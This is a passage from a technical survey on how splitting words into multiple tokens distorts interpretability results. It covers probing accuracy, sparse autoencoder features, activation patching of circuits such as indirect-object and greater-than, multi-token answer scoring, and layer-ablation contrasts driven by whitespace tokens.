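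The probe's formula takes one activation, but a split word has one for each token. Researchers usually use the first token's activation, the last token's, or the average across all the tokens. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) also lists combinations such as the last two tokens' activations side by side. According to *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023), Hugging Face's software uses the first token when it benchmarks tasks that label each word. This is reasonable for models such as BERT, which process a sentence in both directions, but in a GPT-style model, which processes text only from left to right, the first token's activation can't reflect the rest of the word.

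If a tokenizer splits "poor" into po + or, nothing in the input up to "po" distinguishes "poor" from "point" or "police", and no later layer can change that. At "or", the model has received both pieces, but the vector entering the first layer is only the embedding of the token "or", which also ends "error" when that word is split into err + or. A probe at the first token would therefore fail to identify the word at every layer, while a probe at the last token would fail in the earliest layers, even if the model represents "poor" correctly in later ones.

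Averaging activations over a word's tokens avoids picking one, but it discards their order. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) probed a Finnish-to-English translation model that reads single characters. A part-of-speech probe was 88.16% accurate at the last character of a word and 94.80% accurate on the average over all characters. For the other grammatical properties, averaging did 10.9 to 54.1 points worse than feeding the activations in order through an untrained recurrent network. Some of that gap may come from the recurrent network itself, since anything that combines characters in order can also pick up a word's ending from its spelling.

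### How models rebuild a split word

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) summarizes two earlier findings about this process, called detokenization. Feucht and colleagues (2024) reported "token erasure", in which, in the early layers, the last token of a multi-token word loses information about the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues (2025) showed that a representation of the whole word becomes readable at the last token in the early to middle layers, as if the model had an inner lexicon. Both findings suggest that the model replaces its representations of the fragments with a representation of the whole word.

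To study this distortion, Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B encodes as one token and ran each word twice, once intact and once artificially split in two. They treated the intact word's activation as the correct result and compared it with the activation at the split word's last token, at layer 30 of 32. They measured the match by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The word "poor", split as po + or, scored 0.91, while "error", split as err + or, scored 0.48.

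This similarity also predicts behavior. For the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most probable next token was the same as after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. When "advanced" was split into advance + d, the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word.

To find where the rebuilding takes place, Busigin and Pinter copied activations from successful splits into failed ones and measured how much of the similarity gap this closed. In 6,409 pairs with the same last token, such as "poor" and "error", copying the output of the attention heads in layer 1 (counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. In 6,254 pairs with the same first token, such as fo + lder and fo + od, copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward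 block, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. The attention heads therefore bring in a signal about the earlier token, and the feed-forward block combines it with the token already there.

Most of this effect is specific to rebuilding split words, though some could be the ordinary flow of information between neighboring words. Copying the attention output closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, compared with 6.2% for phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

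Words split into more pieces need more layers. The activation at the last token contained enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. Across twelve models, the number of layers needed depended mainly on how the model encodes position. Models with rotary position encoding, including the Llama family, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten.

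In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case by giving chat models whole questions split into single characters. At every layer, they compared each activation with the model's input embeddings and listed the five closest tokens. Their recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. The table gives the range of scores across four multiple-choice benchmarks.

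| Model | Tokens recovered at the best layer (%) | Accuracy lost with character input (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.1–55.4 | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9–71.2 | 30.8–35.8 |

The recovery score is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Either Qwen's accuracy doesn't depend on the missing words, or Qwen represents them in a form that a comparison with input embeddings can't detect.

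The models also recovered words at different depths. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and most of the rest in its middle to late layers. Yet when Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from Llama's activations, accuracy dropped sharply if they started in the early layers and barely changed if they started after the later rise in recovery. The layer where most words become readable is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for the answer.

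Llama recovered later than the one to five layers that Busigin and Pinter found for models of this type, possibly because the two studies used different inputs and read the activations in different ways. One study used a single split word, and the other used an entire question split into characters.

### When a property looks absent or late

A probe's accuracy depends on what fraction of the test words are split into multiple tokens. Suppose a probe at layer 2 is 90% accurate on one-token words and 60% accurate on split words, because the model has not finished combining their tokens at that layer. The same probe on the same model would be 84% accurate on a test set with 80% one-token words, but 72% accurate on a test set with 40%.

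The groups that researchers want to compare often differ in how many tokens their words are split into. Tokenizers split rare names more than common ones, and most split other languages more than English. If a probe can read the nationality of famous people at layer 3 but that of obscure people only at layer 7, the model may store less information about the obscure people, or it may take more layers to combine the tokens in their names. Two models with different tokenizers can also appear to differ on identical words only because they split them differently.

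The size of the delay for naturally split words is unknown. Busigin and Pinter could study only words with a one-token form, because other words have no intact version to compare with. This excludes most rare words, technical terms and proper names, for which the problem probably matters most. The artificial splits in the study are also noncanonical. The model may assemble a naturally split name like "Kannapolis" better than an artificially split word, because it always receives the name in the same two pieces, or worse, because the name is rare.

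Split words can make a task look easier as well as harder. Hiraoka and Inui left them out of their spelling probes because a model can sometimes name a letter in a split word without knowing how any token is spelled. If a tokenizer splits "tokens" into token + s, for example, the last letter is a token of its own.

Researchers may be able to detect words that a model has failed to assemble. Busigin and Pinter fitted a direction in Llama 2's layer 2 activations that separates successful from failed splits. Its AUC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences, and it fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. They compared only the best and worst fifths of the splits, so the method would be less accurate on the many cases in between.

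### Probes that recognize tokens

A probe may learn which label usually goes with each token instead of detecting a property the model has computed. If the last token of "Kannapolis" is "apolis", a probe for town names could succeed by recognizing that token, regardless of what the model encodes about the town. Probes could use similar shortcuts on models that process whole words, so not all such shortcuts are tokenization artifacts, but the tokenizer determines which word fragments a probe can recognize.

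*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) cites a finding by Bisazza and Tump that a probe predicted even a randomly assigned feature with high accuracy when the same words appeared in training and testing. Hewitt and Liang turned random labels into a control in 2019. As Datta and colleagues explain, a researcher gives each word a random label, trains a second probe on those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. A small difference means the real probe may have memorized words.

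Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the model. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Pythia 6.9B, whose developers released its untrained weights. The table's last column shows how often the trained model scored the right answer above one wrong alternative. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Task | Probe, untrained model (%) | Probe, trained model (%) | Trained model's own choice (%) |
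|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 86 | 100 | 63 |
| Whether a comparison is true | 89 | 99 | 51 |
| Who received an object | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| "Is" or "are" after a short phrase | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The untrained model's scores in the first column cast doubt on the evidence from the number tasks that the trained model encodes which number is greater but fails to output it. No pair of numbers appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, but individual numbers did, so a probe can learn that the token "84" usually belongs to the larger number and "12" to the smaller. He and colleagues conclude that these results do not show that the model encodes the comparison. For "is" and "are", the untrained score is much closer to chance, so most of what the probe detects there must come from the language model's training.

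Shuffling the labels, a common check, did not reveal the problem. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 56%, because shuffling also breaks the link between a token and its usual label. The third task shows that a probe can get more than token identity from an untrained network. Its paired prompts contain the same tokens in a different order, so the 92% must come at least partly from word order, which even random layers preserve to some extent.

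*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues generally for such baselines. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result with an untrained BERT model, whose activations let a simple probe predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Because beating chance is too easy, the paper recommends comparing a probe's result with those from randomized networks.

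A baseline that uses only the text can serve the same purpose. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. The probe got all the labels right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 83.3% for a classifier that only counted words. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and the word-count classifier to 38.6%. The probe had evidently found something beyond the vocabulary, though much less than the 94.0% suggests.

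### Sparse autoencoder features that follow one token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for properties without being told what to look for. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and most of the strengths z are zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and describe what those texts have in common, usually with the help of a language model.

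Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, then tested whether it could use each description to tell where the feature was active. Among the larger models, trained models and their randomized copies had similar scores. The scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector. The good scores on randomized models therefore depend on each token having a consistent vector.

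In the texts that most activated one feature from a randomized model, the active token was always "Stark". The texts were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Llama's description of the feature, as representing people or entities with authority over something, was therefore misleading.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In randomized models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

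Sparse autoencoder features that seem to detect reasoning can also respond to particular tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning, which significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features.

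That range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, the share with large effects, where average activity rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, was 23% to 66%. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest response to several kinds of insertion, which makes finding an effect more likely.

A harder test covered 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to write non-reasoning text that activated it and to paraphrase reasoning text so that it did not activate. None of the features passed. This is strong evidence against any of them being a reasoning detector, but the model could still represent reasoning in a combination of features.

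In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model, freezing parts of it at random values and training the rest on an ordinary model. The best of these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 when single features served as probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, though these results don't reveal a token shortcut.

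### A result that survived the check

Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology*, studied how much a word reveals about the pitch at which people say it. They used recordings in ten languages, including tonal languages such as Cantonese, where pitch distinguishes words, and others such as English, where it does not. Their measure was mutual information:

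MI(pitch; text) = H(pitch) − H(pitch | text)

H is the uncertainty about the pitch, so the difference is how much of this uncertainty the text removes. The difference was higher on average in tonal languages, as expected, with methods that treated each word as a unit. It no longer clearly separated the types of language with two language models that also used the surrounding text.

Tokenization might have kept the types of language from separating clearly. The language models used only the last token of each split word, and English had more one-token words than the other languages. Wilcox and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a limit on tokens per word, lowering it step by step until only one-token words remained. The estimates rose for most languages, so the original figures were probably slightly too low, but the types of language still did not separate clearly.

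The check rules out split words as the main reason for that negative result. The main finding about tonal languages came from the other methods and did not depend on this check. The check also left the languages with different amounts of data. In addition, the language models were fine-tuned for this task, so the experiment did not probe fixed activations.

### Controls for a probing study

For most probes, a researcher can check for this distortion by reporting accuracy separately for words of one, two and more tokens, or by comparing groups of words with matching token counts. Artificially splitting words that have a one-token form shows how much the split alone changes the result at each layer.

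A probe's training and test sets can share a word even when they share no token IDs, because "Dog", "dog" and " dog" are three different tokens. He et al. found this overlap when they probed for categories such as "animal" in the vectors that a model uses to score its output tokens. In their first version, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant of the same word in the training data. Grouping tokens by spelling, ignoring capitals and spaces, lowered typical accuracy only from 87.4% to 84.1%, but accuracy for one category fell to chance.

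When a probe is evaluated on split words, its training and test data must share no tokens, as well as no whole words. Otherwise, a probe that reads last tokens could be tested on a town name that is new to it but ends in "apolis", a token it saw in training. Datta and colleagues ruled out both kinds of overlap.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second probe that identifies the last visible token from the same kind of activations that the main probe uses. If both probes become accurate at the same layers, the main probe may be relying on that token.

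Probing several token positions can show whether a property is absent or just stored elsewhere, but each position needs its own probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction to the last token of a text and found that it lost accuracy when applied to every token, with the highest score kept. The paper attributes the drop to reading the direction at positions where it was not fitted, so the drop does not show that the other tokens lacked the information.

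## How do multi-token names and answers distort circuit and attribution analyses?

Researchers who trace how a model computes its output usually want two prompts whose tokens line up and a single-token answer. When a name or number takes several tokens, they can copy the wrong activation or score only part of the answer. Most studies avoid the problem by leaving such words out, so their findings apply only to words whose tokenization fits the method. In one well-known test about years, GPT-2 small scores 100% and the much larger Llama 3 8B scores 0%, apparently because their tokenizers split years differently.

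### Activation patching and the logit lens

A probe can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by changing the activation. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the method with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
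3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change which landmark the model answers about. Researchers repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A researcher who copies in the activation from "Tower" has to choose which of the four positions to overwrite, and the other three may still carry information about the Colosseum to later layers. If the answer stays "Rome", the reason could be the position chosen rather than the layer patched.

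The logit lens reads a prediction from an intermediate layer. It takes an activation h and applies the step that normally follows the last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W is the matrix that gives each vocabulary entry a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank single tokens, so a multi-token answer can appear only as its first token.

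Lincroft and colleagues saw this in a workshop with 13 philosophy students. One student, who was looking for gender stereotypes, gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending in "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, and the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The lens can't distinguish "copilot" from "coworker". The token "steward" is also ambiguous because it could be the whole word or the start of "stewardess", and only "stewardess" would clearly support the stereotype.

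### A one-token name and a three-token name

Suppose a tokenizer has a token for "Mary" but splits "Persephone" into three. The same sentence then looks like this with each name:

`When | Mary | and | John | went | to | the | store | , | John | gave | a | drink | to`

`When | Per | seph | one | and | John | went | to | the | store | , | John | gave | a | drink | to`

From "and" onward, every token in the second line comes two positions later than in the first. The table shows what a researcher would swap if they matched tokens by position number.

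| Position | Prompt with "Mary" | Prompt with "Persephone" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mary | Per |
| 4 | John (first mention) | one |
| 6 | to | John (first mention) |
| 10 | John (second mention) | store |
| 14 | to (end of prompt) | a |

Copying position 10 from the "Mary" prompt would overwrite "store" with "John". If the prediction didn't change, the researcher might wrongly conclude that this layer doesn't use the second mention of John.

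Matching tokens by their role in the sentence fixes most of these pairs, but "Mary" could still be paired with any of the three tokens in "Persephone". The model has received the whole name only at the last token, "one", but if it has to answer "Persephone", it must write "Per" first. Tokens matched by role can also carry different position information, because GPT-2 adds a position-specific vector to each token's embedding.

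### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used only names, places and objects that were single tokens. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one with "Mary" above, where the right answer is the person who receives the drink. Grammatically this person is the indirect object. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates and measured success by the difference in logits, which are the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities:

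logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Using path patching, which limits a patch's effect to chosen connections, they identified a circuit (a subset of a model's components that carries out a task) of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

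To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. Even with single-token names, they had to compute these averages separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

The copying step would have to work differently for a name of several tokens, such as "Persephone" when it is split into "Per", "seph" and "one". A name mover head that copies the token it attends to would have to attend to "Per", because copying from the last token would produce "one". After writing "Per", the model would need another step to continue with "seph". GPT-2's induction heads could do this, since they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. But in Wang and colleagues'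 circuit, the induction heads instead signal where the repeated name first appeared.

Wang and colleagues did test sentences outside their original format. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell to 1.23 and GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. This weakness could be anticipated from the circuit, which relies on finding the repeated name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also tests the circuit on prompts that repeat the indirect object. These experiments vary the sentence, but nobody seems to have published a test of the circuit on multi-token names.

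Later studies have kept the restriction. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) defines the task as having single-token names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists the single-token answer as one reason for choosing the task, because it makes success easy to score.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and checked whether it assigned higher probability to endings above 32. They needed years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in half, as it splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so that the model could finish the prompt with one two-digit token.

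This does not work for common years, such as multiples of 100 and those in the 20th century, because they are single tokens. The tokenizer never splits 1700 into 17 and 00, for example, so a prompt ending in "17" would cause the partial token problem described earlier. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years, along with the highest and lowest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer with a normal split.

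They measured performance as the total probability of the later years minus that of the other years. This difference averaged 81.7 percentage points. In the circuit they found, attention heads carry the starting year's last two digits to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of higher numbers. The circuit kept 89.5% of the full model's performance when the rest of the model received a prompt with a starting year ending in 01.

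Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on three other kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Performance recovered by the original circuit (%) |
|---|---|
| An event started in 17YY and ended in 17… | 98.8 |
| A price ranges from $17YY to $17… | 88.9 |
| A list of rising years, ending in 17YY and 17… | 67.8 |

Adding one feed-forward block and two heads raised the last figure to 90.3%. GPT-2 also used the circuit where it shouldn't have. When a prompt gave the year an event ended and called for the year it started, GPT-2 predicted a later year.

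The circuit therefore covers more than one sentence template, but in all of these prompts the answer is the second part of a split number. They don't show how GPT-2 completes a prompt about a war that began in 1914, where the natural answer is a single token such as 1918 and the model must predict the century and the final digits together.

The filter also makes the test specific to GPT-2's tokenizer. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, gave the same prompts to Llama 3 8B, whose tokenizer splits 1732 into 173 and 2. Llama was presumably never trained on text in which one two-digit number token follows another, so it output whitespace after "17", and its accuracy was 0.0%. That score isn't evidence that Llama can't compare years, and the researchers left the model out of this experiment.

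If the prompt ended before the year, Llama could write the year in its usual tokens. But its first token would then contain three digits of the answer, so Llama would have to make a different calculation from GPT-2's. The two circuits would therefore not be directly comparable, even if the behavioral test were fair.

### How far the filtered results reach

Restricting a dataset to single-token names and answers can make it unrepresentative of the task. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the last letter of a three-letter acronym. They kept only examples in which each word and each letter of the acronym was a single token, which produced phrases such as "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ". This filter excludes familiar acronyms whose letters share a token. The three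 attention heads they identified may work the same way on real acronyms, but that can't be tested with this dataset.

The same filter can also select different problems for different models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) followed earlier work and used only addition problems whose numbers and answers are single tokens. This allows sums up to 999 with Llama 3.1's three-digit tokens, but would allow only sums up to 9 with Qwen 2.5's single-digit tokens. Rai and colleagues report comparisons between addition circuits only for Llama.

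Their main experiment gives a reason not to assume that a circuit will work on longer names. They created several versions of each of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one, then found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Both circuits worked on each other's versions in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. For the indirect-object task, both worked in just 3 of 21 pairs. The versions did not vary the number of tokens per name, so the size of that effect is unknown, but other changes that left the task the same often made a circuit fail.

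Adding multi-token names to the dataset would not necessarily reveal whether the model uses a different mechanism for them. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using a mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They scored circuits by faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, about as well as circuits found for each task separately. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, so the two tasks use different mechanisms.

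A circuit found on a mixture of short and long names could combine two mechanisms and still look like one good explanation. Finding a separate circuit for each name length and testing it on names of the other length would show whether the mechanisms differ.

Haklay and colleagues developed a way to include phrases of different lengths. They divide each prompt into spans with a shared role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. To score a connection between two components, they add its effects over all the tokens in the relevant spans, then average over the prompts:

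span score = (1 ÷ number of prompts) × Σ over prompts Σ over tokens in the spans (effect of the connection)

The method needs far fewer connections than one that ignores position to reproduce GPT-2's greater-than predictions equally well.

Good spans do not always match words. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose spans for the greater-than prompts, and it grouped all four digits of the starting year. When they also told it which tokens influenced GPT-2 most, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as in the human-designed version. Small circuits reproduced GPT-2's predictions better with the year split this way, although larger ones did better with it kept whole. GPT-2 evidently uses the tokenizer's split, so treating a year as one unit can hide a step in the computation.

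Spans also have to appear in the same order in every prompt. One of the study's own tasks, on gender stereotypes about jobs, still used only single-token professions, so there is less evidence that spans work for names of different lengths than the method's purpose would lead readers to expect.

### Scoring an answer of several tokens

According to Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, almost all research of this kind uses single-token answers. For longer answers, researchers can score only the first token, but a component can then get credit for a first token that many answers share.

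Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Wealth of Nations* and should answer "Adam Smith", and a researcher replaces one attention head's output with its output from another prompt. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Probability | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| "Adam" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "Smith" after "Adam" | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "Adam Smith" | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The first-token score rises sixfold, so the head appears to store the answer. But the probability of the full name rises by only a third, because the patch mostly promotes other names that begin with "Adam". A head that helps the model choose "Smith" after "Adam" would get no credit under the first-token score. The first-token logit difference between Adam Smith and Adam Lambert would be zero for every component, since both names start with the same token.

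The same limit applies to logit attribution, which García-Carrasco and colleagues used to find the heads responsible for wrong acronyms. It multiplies a head's output h by the vector that the model uses to score one token k:

contribution to token k = W[k] · h

The matrix W has one such vector for each vocabulary entry. It has none for "Adam Smith", so a researcher has to measure the contributions to "Adam" and "Smith" separately, at the positions where the model predicts them.

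Sun describes two ways to measure a patch's effect on all the answer's tokens. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

Let P be the model's probabilities before the patch, P′ its probabilities afterward, p the prompt, and t₁* to tₙ* the tokens of the right answer. Next-token patching adds the change at every token, with the right earlier tokens already in place:

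KL(P(t₁ | p) ‖ P′(t₁ | p)) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ KL(P(tᵢ | p, t₁*…tᵢ₋₁*) ‖ P′(tᵢ | p, t₁*…tᵢ₋₁*))

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of all possible sequences of n tokens:

KL(P(t₁…tₙ | p) ‖ P′(t₁…tₙ | p))

For two tokens, this equals:

KL(P(t₁ | p) ‖ P′(t₁ | p)) + Σ over t₁ of P(t₁ | p) × KL(P(t₂ | p, t₁) ‖ P′(t₂ | p, t₁))

The two methods differ in the second term. Next-token patching includes only what follows the correct first token, while joint-token patching includes every first token, weighted by its probability under the unpatched model. Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 0.1, and a patch leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged but shifts those of the second token by 2 nats in some cases.

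| When the patch changes the second token | Next-token score | Joint-token score |
|---|---|---|
| Only after "Adam" | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Only after other first tokens | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Next-token patching can miss a component that matters only after the model has started a different answer. Joint-token patching can assign almost no importance to a component that is essential for finishing the right answer, if the model rarely begins that answer. Joint-token patching also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to estimate a sum over possible beginnings, and the number of these grows rapidly with length.

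Both scores are KL divergences, which are never negative, so neither shows whether the patch helped or harmed the answer. Also reporting the change in the full answer's log-probability would show this. The next-token score sums one term per token, so its total depends on how the tokenizer splits the answer. It can be used to rank components within one model, but not to compare totals between models with different tokenizers.

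Sun used next-token patching to find addition circuits in Gemma 2 2B for numbers of one to eight digits, so researchers need not limit themselves to one-token answers. The circuits fell into groups according to the lengths of the two numbers, and Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that the order of the numbers does not matter. Gemma gives each digit its own token, so problems that differ in digit count also differ in token count. The groups might be different with a tokenizer that puts several digits in one token.

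For open-ended answers, Sun saves activations from a run in which padding tokens replace the answer, then copies them into a run with the real answer. The padding makes the two inputs equally long, so their positions match. Scores for individual tokens are less informative about long outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) points out that they miss broader changes in what a model writes.

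### From token scores to word scores

Input attribution estimates how much each token of a prompt influenced the output. One common method multiplies a token's embedding by the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to small changes in that embedding. Haklay and colleagues used this method to guide their choice of spans. Readers usually want one score per word, so when a word is split into several tokens, researchers have to combine the tokens' scores.

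The choice of rule can change which word looks most important. The example below uses three words from the Kannapolis sentence, the GPT-4 split shown earlier, and invented scores.

| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Kannapolis | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| rrrracing | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Summing the scores of each word's pieces ranks "rrrracing" first, averaging them ranks "Summer" first, and taking the maximum ranks "Kannapolis" first. The mean depends on the number of pieces, as mean log-probability per token does, and here it favors the unsplit word. The maximum uses only the highest-scoring piece of each word.

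A sum has the clearest meaning when the scores estimate the effect of replacing each token. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, estimates this effect as:

effect ≈ (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient

Adding these estimates for two pieces of a word gives the estimate for replacing both at once, which is what a researcher wants to know. This works only if the estimates keep their signs. Haklay and colleagues' input scores are always positive, and adding them tends to favor words with many pieces.

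Keeping the signs creates a different problem, because opposite effects cancel. If one token of a name scores 0.5 and the other −0.5, the name's total is zero, although the model responds strongly to both. Haklay and colleagues' span scores are also signed sums, so they can hide an effect in this way.

Haklay and colleagues measured how much the rule for combining scores over all positions in a prompt affects the results. They ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by importance for the indirect-object task. When they let positive and negative effects cancel instead of adding their sizes, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed. When they used the largest effect instead of the total size, 17.5% changed. Using different samples of prompts with the same rule changed only about 4%. The experiment combined scores over all positions in a prompt, not over the tokens of a single word, so it does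 not measure the error for split words. It does show that the rule can matter much more than the sample.

Researchers can measure an important word's effect directly by replacing all of its tokens at once and recording how the output changes. The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, because otherwise every later token changes position, as happened with "Persephone".

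## Can the mix of tokens in a text create a false finding about a model's layers?

Yes. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that early layers seemed to matter more for mathematics than for encyclopedia text in every model they tested. This difference came from one kind of token, the lone space, which is more common in mathematical text. When they left out whitespace, the result reversed in all three models they examined in detail.

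### The apparent finding

To find out which layers a task depends on, researchers can disturb some of them and measure how much the model's predictions suffer. Activation patching usually replaces an activation at a chosen position, but Li and colleagues disturbed every position in a whole band of layers, either the first third or the last third. They mixed each layer's output h with m, the average output of that layer at the same position across all the texts in the collection:

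h′ = 0.8h + 0.2m

They did this with solutions from GSM8K and with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then compared the model's most probable next token with the token three places ahead, called the target token. The model still predicted the next token as usual, but its prediction counted as correct only if it matched the target token.

The damage from a disturbance is the accuracy it removes:

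D = accuracy without the disturbance − accuracy with it

The main measure is a difference of differences, called the contrast here:

contrast = [D(early, math) − D(early, prose)] − [D(late, math) − D(late, prose)]

The first bracket is the extra damage to math from disturbing the early layers, and the second is the extra damage from disturbing the late layers. A positive contrast could be read as evidence that the early layers specialize in mathematics.

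The contrast was +0.025 for Qwen 2.5 7B, +0.043 for Llama 3.2 3B and +0.042 for Gemma 2 2B, or 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. All three were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the contrast was also positive for three base models. This agreement across model families is less convincing than it would normally be, because the same difference between the two collections of text was present for every model.

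That difference comes from the lone spaces that tokenizers leave before numbers, as in the earlier example of " 12". According to Zai and Klampanos (2026), in *Peek2*, the splitting rule used by Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 does attach a space to a following punctuation mark. For Llama 3, the rule splits "15 - 6 = 9" like this:

`15 | ·- | · | 6 | ·= | · | 9`

Two of the seven pieces are lone spaces. Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the target tokens in GSM8K, depending on the model, but less than 3% in Wikitext.

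### Splitting the result by token type

Li and colleagues sorted the targets into five types and calculated the contrast for each. Function words are words such as "the" and "of", and content words are all the others.

| Target tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
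| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

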